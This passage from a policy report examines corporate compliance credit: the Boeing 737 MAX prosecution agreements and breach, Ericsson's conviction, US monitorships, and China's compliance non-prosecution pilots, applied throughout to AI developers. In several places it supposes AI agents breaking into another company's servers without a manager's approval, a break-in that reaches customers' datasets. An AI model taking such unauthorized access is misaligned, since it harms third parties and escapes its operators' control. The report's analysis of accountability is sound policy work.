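The Department also reviewed the monitors already in place and ended some appointments early. In March 2025 the mining and trading company Glencore learned that it would lose the two monitors it had accepted when its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to bribery and price manipulation in 2022. The monitors had been due to stay until 2026.

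The department-wide policy of March 2026 goes further and rules out monitors for companies that receive a declination or a near-miss agreement. In the sample that Gallo and colleagues studied, 27 of the 59 monitored companies had voluntarily disclosed their wrongdoing, under the study's looser definition. Many of them could have avoided a monitor under today's rules. Ruling out monitors strengthens the reward for disclosure, but a company can report one offense honestly and still have controls too weak to catch the next.

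Monitors would now be uncommon even if prosecutors were as willing to use them as before. Gibson Dunn counted only 14 DPAs and NPAs in 2025, so if a third of them still included monitors, there would be about five. Most companies that settle report on their own progress instead, and prosecutors have to decide how much to believe them. An AI developer that accepted a monitor in a settlement could also lose it after the next change of policy, as Glencore did.

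## What happens when a company breaks its agreement

When a company breaks a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can pursue the suspended charge, but they seldom declare a breach. The aircraft maker Boeing is the closest precedent for an AI developer, because flaws in its engineering can kill hundreds of people. In 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken its agreement over the 737 MAX airliner, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea, and Boeing later reached a second agreement and was not convicted.

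### Deceiving the regulator about flight software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up in an extreme high-speed turn that airliners perform only in certification tests. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that MCAS could activate only in that kind of turn.

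Boeing then changed the software so that it could also activate at low speeds, including around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA officials who decide whether a plane is fit to fly, but not the separate group that sets pilot training. In August 2016 that group had provisionally decided that pilots of the previous 737 needed only a few hours of training on a computer and no flight simulator sessions.

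According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which Boeing accepts as true, the company's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator in November 2016. "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague. The two men then deliberately hid the change from the training group. Prosecutors put Boeing's gain at $243.6 million, which was Boeing's own estimate of what simulator training would have cost.

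One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, both shortly after takeoff. MCAS had activated on both flights. The crashes killed 346 people.

### The 2021 agreement

Prosecutors concluded they could not prove any charge that directly covered the deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consolidated Response for the United States* (2025), a brief in a later appeal. The most serious crime they thought they could prove was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the FAA's work. They could have insisted on a guilty plea to that charge, but in January 2021 they suspended it under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA).

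Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a fine of $243.6 million. The fine was at the bottom of the guideline range and equaled what Boeing had gained.

Boeing had not reported the offense, and prosecutors wrote that its response had frustrated their investigation for the first six months. The company also had a 1989 conviction, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement and a 2015 civil settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. In Boeing's favor, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) lists new top leaders, a board safety committee, and a reorganization that had engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the business units.

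Prosecutors let Boeing report on its own progress instead of requiring an independent monitor, partly because only two pilots had deceived the FAA and senior managers had not helped them. This reasoning made sense for the fraud but had little bearing on whether Boeing's factories were building planes properly.

### The door plug and the breach

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Federal accident investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could make a repair, and Boeing had no record of its removal.

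Prosecutors could have extended the agreement by up to a year, but they let it expire. They then had six months to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises. If it had, they had to ask the court to dismiss the charge permanently. On May 14, 2024, after meeting with the families for five and a half hours, they declared that Boeing had breached the agreement.

The agreement required Boeing to have a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing had appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020 and trained staff to be open with regulators, which addressed the kind of deception behind the original charge. But prosecutors found that it had not extended the program far enough into manufacturing.

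They connected poor manufacturing to fraud through Boeing's paperwork. Before delivering a MAX to a US customer, a Boeing employee certifies to the FAA that the plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. That employee relies on records in which mechanics and inspectors stamp each step as complete. If the records are false or incomplete, the certificate may be false too. The U.S. Department of Justice described these failures:

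- **Work done out of order.** Boeing's own assessments warned that completing skipped steps later could lead it to deliver unsafe planes. Senior executives still put moving planes through the factory first, and compliance staff took no part in the assessments.
- **Missing removal records.** Boeing received many reports that workers had broken its rules on recording the parts they removed. Without a record, it could not check that someone had put a part back correctly.
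- **False stamps.** After hundreds of reports of improper stamping, Boeing issued training but did not test well enough whether it worked. In April 2024 Boeing disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

Prosecutors' account of the breach does not mention the door plug, although a missing record of its removal was part of that failure. The agreement was about fraud, so loose or missing bolts did not in themselves break it. Prosecutors could address factory practices only because aviation law requires a certificate for each plane. Federal law requires no such certificate for each AI model, so an AI developer that settled a charge of lying to officials might have to improve how it communicates with them but not how it contains its models.

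It is also unclear whether prosecutors would have found a breach without the accident. Boeing had been reporting to them for three years while its own staff raised many of these problems. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the families' lawyer Paul Cassell treats the door plug as one of the failures that led to the finding.

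### From a guilty plea to a second agreement

After the breach, prosecutors considered dismissing the case, signing a new agreement, negotiating a guilty plea or going to trial. The families urged a trial, a fine of $24 billion and a monitor with broad powers. Prosecutors replied that the law capped the fine at twice the gain or loss they could prove beyond a reasonable doubt, which came to $487.2 million.

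In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and pay that maximum, less the $243.6 million it had already paid. The families had objected to letting Boeing propose candidates for monitor, so prosecutors took over that task. They also agreed to support restitution, which is compensation a court orders after a conviction.

Federal judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth, Texas, rejected the deal on December 5, 2024. According to PBS, he objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor. He also thought the court should have a larger role in choosing and supervising the monitor, since Boeing had already broken one agreement.

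Prosecutors could have negotiated a new plea or taken Boeing to trial, which O'Connor had scheduled for June 2025. Talks over a revised plea failed, and on May 29, 2025, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement.

| | DPA, 2021 | Rejected plea, 2024 | NPA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New fine | $243.6m | $243.6m | $243.6m |
| Money for families | $500m | Any restitution the judge ordered | $444.5m |
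| Supervision | Boeing's own reports | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing, plus Boeing's own reports |
| Length | Three years | Three years of probation | Two years |

O'Connor had rejected the plea partly because he wanted stronger supervision, but the agreement that replaced it provided less. News reports often valued the new agreement at $1.1 billion, but Boeing had to spend $455 million of that on its own compliance, quality and safety programs. The rejected plea had contained the same requirement, and spending since July 2024 counted toward that $455 million. Boeing's new payments to others came to $688 million.

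The U.S. Department of Justice gives two main reasons for dropping its demand for a guilty plea. First, prosecutors feared that O'Connor might let Boeing contest whether it had broken the first agreement, because he had written that it was not clear what the company had done to break it. Second, they doubted that Boeing would voluntarily accept any monitor arrangement he would approve. Boeing had also improved its compliance program, and the FAA was watching it more closely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that prosecutors also argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment.

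A new president had also taken office, and the Criminal Division had restricted its use of monitors two weeks before the agreement. The government says the career prosecutors who had sought the guilty plea also supported the new agreement. This weakens the suggestion that new officials simply overruled them, but career prosecutors still have to follow the policies those officials set.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) said that, short of a declination, a non-prosecution agreement is "as good as it gets" for a corporate target. William McGee, a fellow at the American Economic Liberties Project, accused the Justice Department of letting Boeing "pay its way out of any accountability" (*Economic Liberties Slams DOJ’s “Sweetheart Deal” with Boeing Over Deadly 737 MAX*, 2025).

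### Why the judge dismissed a case he thought should continue

A non-prosecution agreement normally doesn't need a judge's approval, but prosecutors had already charged Boeing and needed the court's permission to drop the case. They promised Boeing that they would not prosecute even if Judge O'Connor refused. If he had refused, the charge would have stayed on the court's docket with nobody pursuing it.

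The families argued that this promise made the judge's review meaningless. The government replied that a promise not to prosecute is separate from a request to dismiss, and that a court cannot force prosecutors to try a case. The government is probably right on the second point, but a refusal from O'Connor would have put more pressure on prosecutors if they had not already promised to ignore it.

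O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, but rejected much of the government's reasoning. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) calls the government's claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. The first agreement also gave prosecutors sole discretion to decide whether Boeing had breached it. A jury had acquitted one of the two pilots in a separate case, but he had argued that he was a scapegoat for failures in Boeing's corporate culture, and that defense would hardly help Boeing.

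O'Connor was especially critical of letting Boeing choose its own consultant, after the government had insisted in 2024 that the company could not reform without an independent monitor. But under appeals court precedent, he could refuse a dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or violated the victims' rights. He found that they had done none of these.

O'Connor seems right that an acquittal was unlikely, since Boeing had promised not to dispute the facts at trial. Prosecutors had more reason to worry about a challenge to the finding that Boeing had breached its agreement, because O'Connor's own comments in December 2024 had prompted that concern. They could not know in May 2025 that he would later dismiss it, but they could have asked him to rule on the question before giving up on a conviction.

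### What the families could challenge

The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims of federal crimes the right to confer with prosecutors, to be treated fairly and to learn promptly of a plea or deferred prosecution agreement. In February 2020 the Department told a representative of the Ethiopian crash victims' families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was untrue. The Department then signed the 2021 agreement without consulting the families. It later apologized and blamed the false answer on a miscommunication.

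Prosecutors had reasoned that the crime was deceiving the FAA, so the people who died in the crashes were not direct victims. O'Connor disagreed in October 2022. Cassell argues that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. O'Connor also found that prosecutors had violated the families' rights through legal error, not bad faith. He held that he had no power to change the agreement.

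The families appealed twice to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. In December 2023 the court said it was too early to intervene because the criminal case was still open. On March 31, 2026, it ruled that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from their promises. In the same decision, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the court also held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest.

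In a Volokh Conspiracy article, Cassell calls this a "bait-and-switch". The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies could exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused on May 22, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

The court's reasoning is sound but incomplete. After the breach, the families could press for any charge or punishment, and prosecutors met them several times and changed the proposed plea in response. But those meetings came too late for the families to influence the 2021 agreement. Had they been consulted then, they might have argued for a monitor before the factory problems grew. An agreement can easily expire before the courts decide whether prosecutors violated victims' rights in making it.

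The families also disagreed among themselves. More than 110 supported the 2025 agreement or did not oppose it, some because they wanted the case to end or valued the guaranteed money, while 31 brought the final appeals. On behalf of those 31 families, Burns, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus Under the Crime Victims’ Rights Act* that prosecutors' meetings with the families had been "perfunctory". A lawyer for more than 60 other families told O'Connor that calling the meetings perfunctory would be unfair.

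Payments from the new fund were due to begin in September 2026, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). Divided equally, the fund gives each victim's estate about $1.3 million.

If an AI developer lied to a regulator about a model that later killed people, the victims' families might also have to show that the lie led to the deaths before they had a right to be consulted. Even then, they could not stop prosecutors from settling.

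### A breach that led to a conviction

The Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson signed a DPA in December 2019 over bribery in several countries. It paid a criminal penalty of about $520 million and accepted an independent monitor. Prosecutors later found that Ericsson had withheld information about its schemes in Djibouti and China, and had failed to promptly disclose possible misconduct in Iraq.

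In March 2023 Ericsson pleaded guilty to the charges that the agreement had suspended. It paid another $207 million, which raised its criminal penalty by about 40%. It also went on probation until June 2024 and kept its monitor for an extra year.

Ericsson's breach was easier to establish than Boeing's. Whether a company withheld a document is a question of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a compliance program covers a factory "sufficiently". Ericsson had also obstructed the prosecutors, who said its failures had prevented them from charging certain individuals.

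Ericsson survived its conviction. In December 2023 the American phone company AT&T chose it for a network contract worth up to about $14 billion. Governments also had reasons to keep Ericsson healthy, since it is one of the few large alternatives to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The case suggests that prosecutors can convict an important supplier without destroying it.

### Whether Boeing had reason to fear a conviction

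The US government depends on Boeing more heavily. Boeing is one of the world's two main makers of large airliners and builds military aircraft, satellites and the planes that carry the president. In March 2025, two months before the second agreement, the Air Force chose it to build the F-47 fighter. If a conviction had barred Boeing from new contracts, that would have hurt the government too.

A company in that position may doubt that prosecutors would carry out their threat, although the Department did demand a guilty plea in 2024, and Boeing agreed. A conviction also need not interrupt essential supplies, because agencies can keep buying from a convicted contractor if they decide that this serves the government's interests. Prosecutors did not mention Boeing's military work in their reasons for the 2025 agreement. The judge's ruling and the change of administration may explain the outcome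 just as well as that work does, and we can't tell these causes apart from one case.

Boeing avoided a conviction but had to make $688 million in new payments for the breach, nearly three times its original fine but only about 1% of its 2024 revenue. A company choosing between a costly overhaul and the risk of a breach could reasonably conclude from this case that a breach would mean paying more money, but that it could still avoid a conviction, a monitor and a trial.

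The second agreement relies on the same threat as the first. If Boeing breaks it, prosecutors can bring the old charge again, though their willingness to do so may change under a later administration.

The FAA had a more flexible way to punish Boeing. Insurance Journal reported that the agency proposed a $3.1 million fine for violations, some of them related to the door plug, which was tiny for a company of Boeing's size. But after the accident the FAA also limited Boeing to making 38 MAX planes a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. This cost Boeing sales without putting it out of business, and the FAA could relax the limit as the factories improved. No federal agency has a similar power over AI developers. If a developer broke a settlement, prosecutors might have to choose between a fine it could easily afford and a conviction the government did not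 want.

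## China's compliance non-prosecution pilots

Under compliance non-prosecution, Chinese prosecutors do not prosecute a company that corrects itself and passes an evaluation. They have mostly offered this to companies far smaller than Boeing. Prosecutors handled 9,016 cases under this reform between March 2020 and December 2023, whereas American prosecutors averaged 38 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements a year in the decade to 2021. But there is little evidence on whether the companies' improvements lasted. The practice has no clear basis in Chinese law, and the national prosecutors' report on their work in 2025 did not mention it.

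### How a company avoids charges

Chinese prosecutors work in offices called procuratorates, under the Supreme People's Procuratorate. *China Reports First Case of Corporate Non-Prosecution for Data Protection and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the conditions for non-prosecution, based on national guidance and the rules of one Shanghai district. The crime must normally carry less than three years in prison, and the evidence must be sufficient. The company must be operating normally, and it and the individual suspects must plead guilty. The company must also repair the harm or promise to, for example by compensating victims or paying overdue taxes.

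Prosecutors turn away companies whose crimes caused very large losses or had a "negative social impact". They also exclude companies with earlier penalties for the same kind of conduct and those that exist mainly to commit crimes. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Prosecutors check whether the case qualifies and write a report.
2. The company promises in writing to build a compliance program.
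3. Prosecutors hear from the investigators, the victims, the suspects and the company's managers, and the chief prosecutor decides whether to go ahead.
4. The company writes a rectification plan, and prosecutors set an inspection period of up to a year.
5. Where prosecutors think it necessary, an outside panel supervises the work and evaluates the result.
6. Prosecutors hold a public hearing and decide whether to charge the company.

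The panels date from June 3, 2021, when nine bodies, including the finance, justice and environment ministries, issued the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Guiding Opinions on Establishing a Third-Party Supervision and Evaluation Mechanism* (2021). China Justice Observer's *China's Deferred Prosecution* (2021) explains that each panel is chosen by a management committee that includes prosecutors, market regulators and two business associations. Panel members may be lawyers, accountants, tax agents, retired judges or delegates to a people's congress. An American company, by contrast, usually nominates and pays its own monitor. The panel's findings are an "important reference" for prosecutors, who make the final decision.

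Bird & Bird's list of conditions does not include having a compliance program at the time of the offense or voluntarily disclosing the offense. This weakens the incentive to prevent crime. In the scanner maker's example, the authorities had a 2% chance each year of catching an unmonitored company. If that company could then avoid its fine by spending $0.5 million on a new program, waiting would cost it an average of $10,000 a year, compared with $0.5 million a year for monitoring from the start. A real company would also have to give up its gains from the offense and might pay regulators' fines, but it would still have a strong financial reason to wait.

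### The two legal forms

Prosecutors have used two main forms of non-prosecution. In discretionary non-prosecution, they drop a minor case and send the company a written recommendation to improve its controls. China Justice Observer reports criticism that the company then has little reason to follow the recommendation, because it has already avoided charges. In conditional non-prosecution, the company has to reform first, and prosecutors wait until the end of an inspection period to decide whether to charge it.

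Prosecutors handled 5,452 of the 9,016 cases (about 60%) through conditional non-prosecution, according to Zhu's Japanese-language study *Recent Trends in the Punishment of Corporations in China* (2025). In some other cases, they charged the company but asked the court for a lighter sentence because its new compliance program was working.

Chinese law provides for conditional non-prosecution only for minors who face up to a year in prison. Prosecutors who put a company through a conditional procedure therefore had to close the case using a power meant for cases too minor to need punishment.

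This rule worked poorly for large companies. The three-year limit applies to the prison sentence the people involved might receive, which for many economic crimes rises with the amount of money at stake. Zhu describes a company that evaded more than 3.97 million yuan (about $600,000) in tax by declaring false low prices for imported fruit. Three people at the company faced three to ten years in prison, and a large importer could easily evade more. Chinese law generally requires prosecutors to prosecute a serious crime when they have enough evidence, but they spared the company and all three people after it built a compliance program.

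Large companies also have more reason to seek separate treatment from the employees at fault. But for most corporate crimes, Chinese law punishes the company and the responsible individuals together, and treats the company's guilt as a precondition for punishing the individuals. By that logic, prosecutors who don't prosecute a company shouldn't prosecute its managers either. Some did so anyway, which Zhu considers inconsistent with the law.

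Large companies can also be harder to hold liable. Under the traditional definition, a corporate crime is one that the company's decision-making body or a responsible person decided to commit for the company's illegal benefit. Critics point out that much of a large company's business follows custom, without a formal decision that prosecutors could trace to anyone. If an AI developer's agents broke into another company's servers without a manager's approval, the break-in might not meet the definition, although Chinese courts have sometimes held companies liable for crimes employees committed in the course of business.

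### From six offices to the whole country

Local prosecutors had tried something similar in 2002. *Corporate Compliance Non-prosecution Reform in China* (Wang, 2023) reports that prosecutors in the eastern city of Nanjing adopted rules for deferring the prosecution of companies that had committed minor crimes, and that the nearby city of Wuxi had its own version. The Supreme People's Procuratorate stopped these experiments in 2004 because they had no legal basis.

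The idea returned when the government wanted to protect private business. In January 2020 China's top prosecutor, Zhang Jun, told his staff to avoid arresting and charging private entrepreneurs where possible, while pressing their companies to obey the law. Two months later, the Supreme People's Procuratorate chose six local offices in Shanghai, Jiangsu, Shandong and Guangdong for a pilot. It gave them no detailed rules, so each office worked out its own.

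The economic slowdown during the pandemic added to the pressure to keep companies open. Prosecutors also had reason to welcome the work because, according to China Justice Observer, they had lost their main investigative role to a new anti-corruption agency and were looking for other ways to expand their functions.

In spring 2021 the pilot spread to Beijing, Liaoning, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Fujian, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan and Guangdong. By August, 192 procuratorates were taking part, according to Caixin's *China Experiments With Leniency When Prosecuting Companies* (2021). The reform was extended nationwide in April 2022, when the authorities also issued standards for evaluating companies' compliance programs. Courts began to take part in 2023.

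According to Wang's figures, prosecutors had handled 989 cases by March 2022. The total reached 9,016 by the end of 2023, so they must have handled roughly 380 a month over those 21 months, compared with about 40 a month in the first two years. Finding enough qualified people to inspect so many companies would have been difficult, even if many cases did not need a full panel.

Some of this growth may reflect the way prosecutors counted cases. The total includes crimes by a company's owners, managers and key technical staff that were closely related to its business, even if the company itself was not a suspect. Cases commonly involved false tax invoices, pollution, smuggling, workplace accidents and intellectual property violations.

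Neither total separates companies that passed their evaluation from those that failed, so the totals do not show how strict the evaluators were. The 5,452 conditional cases may also include companies that were later charged, since prosecutors decide whether to charge only after the inspection. Wang also cites an official figure that prosecutors declined to charge 38% of the corporate suspects whose cases they handled in 2021. But prosecutors can decline a case for reasons unrelated to reform, such as weak evidence, so this rate does not measure how many companies earned leniency by reforming.

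### The Zhangjiagang wastewater case

One case that the Supreme People's Procuratorate promoted as a model came from Zhangjiagang, a city in Jiangsu and one of the original pilot sites. A stainless steel manufacturer had built a cleaning tank in 2018 without completing an environmental assessment. It then discharged wastewater with far more chemicals than the law allowed. In June 2020, after local environmental officials investigated, three of the company's representatives turned themselves in to the police.

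The company gave prosecutors a plan to correct the problem. In December they dropped the case and asked the environmental authorities to impose administrative penalties, such as fines, instead. Caixin reports that they did so because the pollution had not caused substantial harm. It also notes that the company employed more than 90 people, held some 20 patents and paid more than 4 million yuan a year in tax.

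This was in some ways an easy case for compliance non-prosecution, and most compliance programs are harder to judge. The company had a specific fault to correct, and inspectors could check the correction by sampling the water. The environmental authorities could also keep monitoring the factory after the prosecutors had finished.

The company's jobs, patents and taxes also made it worth protecting, and protecting such companies was part of the reform's purpose. But a company's value to the local economy is not evidence that it has fixed its compliance problems. If prosecutors take that value into account, the most valuable companies may receive leniency for weaker fixes. The same problem would arise with an AI developer that a government considered important to the economy or national security.

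### The first data and cybersecurity case

The case most like one an AI developer might face involved a business that Bird & Bird calls Company Z. It took data from an online food delivery platform without permission for its own business use, causing the platform direct losses of more than 40,000 yuan (about $6,000). Prosecutors in Shanghai's Putuo district investigated it for illegally obtaining data from a computer system, an offense similar to the one in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

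They decided that Company Z was suitable for leniency because the data included no personal information and it had not sold the data to anyone. The staff involved had also pleaded guilty, and the company was willing to compensate the platform, which forgave it. Prosecutors then recommended detailed reforms:

- a department responsible for data compliance;
- a data compliance plan that paid particular attention to where the company's data came from;
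- standard procedures for reporting and approval;
- a compliance assessment of how the company used its technology, to prevent abuse;
- ways for staff to seek advice, and for the company to detect violations;
- a system for classifying data by type and sensitivity, and security rules for staff.

The panel included experts from China's internet regulator, a well-known internet security company and an industry organization. They were better placed to judge technical controls than American monitors, most of whom are former prosecutors. After the inspection period, they found the reforms satisfactory, and a public hearing in May 2022 supported the decision not to prosecute. Bird & Bird describe it as the first reported decision of this kind for a data protection or cybersecurity offense.

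The inspectors relied on inquiries, on-site interviews and investigations, document reviews and training sessions. These methods would show whether Company Z had set up the new department and whether its staff knew the rules. To find out whether its software still took data without permission, an expert would also need to examine the programs and their logs, or test the programs on a website that forbade copying. The on-site work may have included such checks, but Bird & Bird does not report any.

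A serious incident at an AI developer would differ from this case in several ways. Company Z's staff took the data on purpose and could admit it, whereas no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The delivery platform's losses were tiny, and the data were not personal. A break-in that reached customers' datasets and made international news might fail the test for "negative social impact", whatever repairs the developer made. Prosecutors could therefore use the Putuo approach more easily for an AI developer's minor offenses than for the incidents that matter most to safety.

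### What Chinese researchers found

In *Empirical Study on Reform of Corporate Compliance in Involved Enterprises*, Xu and Shen (2024) surveyed five districts and counties in one city in the eastern province of Zhejiang. They found that practice was generally steady and improving, but that there were problems with how cases began, how the procedure ran, and how outsiders supervised and reviewed companies. Prosecutors also had difficulty coordinating with regulators and courts. Xu and Shen recommended strengthening the third-party mechanism, which they considered a weak point, and tailoring the requirements to each company.

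*Practical Patterns and Constructive Paths* (Chen Weidong and Li Guoquan, 2024) studied 15 of the model cases, which the Supreme People's Procuratorate had selected and publicized as examples for other prosecutors to follow. It found that it was unclear when a company should qualify for supervision and how prosecutors should divide responsibility between the company and its people. It also found that the legal grounds for reducing punishment were weak. Ordinary cases were probably no more consistent, since these 15 had been chosen as examples.

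Another legal scholar, Chen Suhao, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Chinese Exploration of Corporate Compliance* (2024), which argues that the reform neither gave companies the expected incentive to comply nor produced the expected gain in efficiency. To receive leniency, companies had to reform as prosecutors required, so they could not be sure of an independent defense. They also gave only limited help in establishing the facts. In Chen's view, compliance had become a way to justify leniency. The cases also did not give other companies clear guidance on what a good compliance program should contain.

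The risk of paper compliance is greatest at small companies, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog. These companies often lack the money and staff to run a real compliance department, so they may adopt a program for the inspection and abandon it afterwards. Liu Xin, a lawyer who had worked for two decades in courts and procuratorates, told Caixin that perfunctory corrections were common before the reform, when prosecutors would decide not to charge a company and then order it to correct itself. He thought the pilot's tighter restrictions were an improvement.

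Cost may limit what the panels can do about it. According to the blog, prosecutors often pay to monitor small companies, which can't afford it themselves. A panel on a fixed public budget has less reason than an American monitor to prolong its work, but it may be unable to pay for thorough testing. Yang Chunlei, a deputy head of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, acknowledged in 2021 that prosecutors would need more staff to make the reform work.

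None of this research appears to have compared companies' later offenses after evaluation with those of similar companies that prosecutors charged, so it doesn't show whether the pilots reduced crime. According to Peng Yixuan, a lawyer in Beijing, local prosecutors worried about repeat offenses, and it was unclear whether the prosecutor who had handled a case would be held responsible for one. Ma Xianxing, a chief prosecutor in Changsha, suggested holding prosecutors and panels responsible if they had treated the process as a formality. That seems better than blaming them for every new offense, which would discourage them from looking for any.

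### Whether small companies are the right target

The Global Anticorruption Blog argues that China offered leniency to the wrong companies. At a large company, the executives who decide whether to report a crime often had no part in it, and they want to protect a valuable business. At a small company, the owner may have committed the crime, and may also care little about the company as a legal entity. The blog cites an article on the Supreme People's Procuratorate's website acknowledging that owners would rather close a company and open another than pay for a compliance program.

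According to the blog, spending public money on these companies is also unfair to competitors that obeyed the law and paid for their own programs. To improve small companies' compliance, the government could give tax subsidies to those that invest in it.

Supporters reply that prosecution can destroy a small company, and that many small companies know little about compliance and need help to start. Small and midsize businesses made up 99.8% of Chinese companies in 2018, so a reform that excluded them would reach very few. In comments on the blog's article, one reader suggested that prosecutors might be gaining experience on small companies before moving to large ones. Another thought it would be unjust to offer leniency only to big business. The blog's author doubted that experience with family firms would transfer well, because large companies have different structures.

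The critics are right that the pilots gave owners little reason to report crimes. But the reform's supporters mainly wanted to keep businesses open and prevent further offenses, and neither goal requires companies to report themselves. The evidence about later offending that would help show whether they succeeded is missing. The critics' argument about disclosure is stronger for a major AI developer, which resembles the large companies targeted in the blog's proposal.

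### Whether owners should share the leniency

Many of the pilots spared people as well as companies. Wang describes different local approaches to this "double non-prosecution". Some prosecutors let the company off but punished the people responsible. Others thought this made little sense for family businesses, which could collapse if the owner went to prison. Prosecutors in Nanjing's Jianye district spared the owners of small and midsize companies but punished the individuals responsible at large ones. Wang favors a similar distinction by size.

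In one case from Suizhou, a city in Hubei, prosecutors investigated three people over a serious workplace accident. The company was not a suspect, but it voluntarily improved its compliance, and prosecutors then declined to charge the three, who had also surrendered, pleaded guilty and paid compensation. Zhu questions whether prosecutors in such cases should impose duties on a company that cannot be prosecuted, and then reward individuals because the company has met those duties.

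Leniency for an owner solves one problem with compliance credit, since the person who decides on compliance in a family business also receives the benefit. But owners who expect to go free after a rectification have less to fear from committing the crime. The main argument for sparing owners would not apply to a large AI developer, because its professional managers can be replaced.

### Corruption and the missing legal basis

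Prosecutors who can decide a company's future may be open to bribes or favoritism. An anonymous source warned Caixin that the pilots could invite corruption if nobody supervised prosecutors properly. According to a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, small cases are especially risky because the public pays little attention to them, although its author had not found any actual corruption at the time. Li Fenfei, a law professor at Renmin University of China, replied that prosecutors should make the process more open. Public hearings and outside panels make it more open, but prosecutors help run the committee that chooses the panels.

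The objection that the pilots lack a legal basis is harder to answer. Li told Caixin in 2021 that only minor cases qualified, but the fruit importer's case shows that prosecutors did not always follow that limit. Many Chinese scholars want the Criminal Procedure Law to allow conditional non-prosecution for companies. Some would restrict it to minor crimes, but Zhu objects that prosecutors can already drop those cases, so the change would add little and leave companies with too weak an incentive. Others would extend it to serious crimes, except extreme ones such as terrorism.

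Zhu doubts that a change in procedure would be enough. A compliance program built after a serious crime may justify a lighter punishment, because the company is now less likely to offend again, but it does not make the original crime less wrong. Scholars who draw on a German theory of responsibility reply that punishment is only worth imposing if it is needed to prevent crime. If a compliance program would prevent future offenses better than a fine, they argue, the law can require the program instead.

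Chen Weidong and Li Guoquan propose a compromise that would also give companies a reason to act earlier. They would make compliance a ground for lighter punishment in the Criminal Law. Courts would have to reduce a company's punishment if it already had an effective compliance program at the time of the offense, and could choose to reduce it if the company built one promptly afterwards. Other scholars would add a harsher penalty for any company that received leniency and committed the same kind of crime again within five years.

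### What became of the reform

The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Work Report* (2026), which Zhang's successor Ying Yong presented to the national legislature on March 9, covers 2025 and does not mention the corporate compliance reform. It discusses conditional non-prosecution only for minors, 16,008 of whom received it that year.

Its section on companies is mostly about officials who abuse their powers against them. Prosecutors handled 19,900 cases in a campaign against investigations that officials opened for profit or illegally pursued outside their own region. They made investigators withdraw 2,471 cases, declined to charge 3,539 people, and secured the release or return of 2.63 billion yuan in wrongly seized or frozen property. These abuses cast doubt on a reform that required companies to plead guilty to receive leniency. An innocent company with frozen accounts might confess and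 promise to reform because it could not afford to wait for a trial.

The practice may be continuing even though the report does not mention it. In July 2025, Zhu still described the reform as under way. Prosecutors also issued 17,000 recommendations that year about poor management in organizations and industries where they had handled cases. They could therefore keep using the weaker form of the bargain, in which they drop a minor case and recommend improvements, without a national campaign.

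Legislators have not so far given the stronger form a legal basis. On November 2, 2026, they began considering a 55-article draft revision of the Criminal Procedure Law. Yicai's *China Plans to Revise the Criminal Procedure Law* (2026) lists the draft's seven main areas, which include detention, seized property and cases involving minors, but not leniency for companies. One change could still affect companies that plead guilty. Sun, Li and Liu (2026), in *Banning the Presumption of Guilt*, report that courts would generally be expected to accept prosecutors' sentencing recommendations only after finding the plea voluntary and the sentence appropriate. This would give some protection to companies that are charged, but not to those that plead guilty to avoid charges, because their cases never come before a judge.

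The legislature has since opened the draft to public comment (An 2026, *Fourth Revision of the Criminal Procedure Law*), so it could still add a provision for companies. The critics An quotes were more concerned about sealing minor offenders' records, holding open hearings on appeals and getting witnesses to testify in court.

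## How compliance credit for an AI developer could be designed

AI developers can already earn some legal credit for safety work in the European Union and in Texas, and researchers have proposed more such schemes. None of these would help a developer much if its agents broke into another company. A settlement after such a break-in could set deadlines and tests that outsiders can check. Finding evaluators who are independent enough would be harder, and so would setting a penalty that would still deter a developer when a competitor was about to launch a better model.

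### Existing and proposed credits

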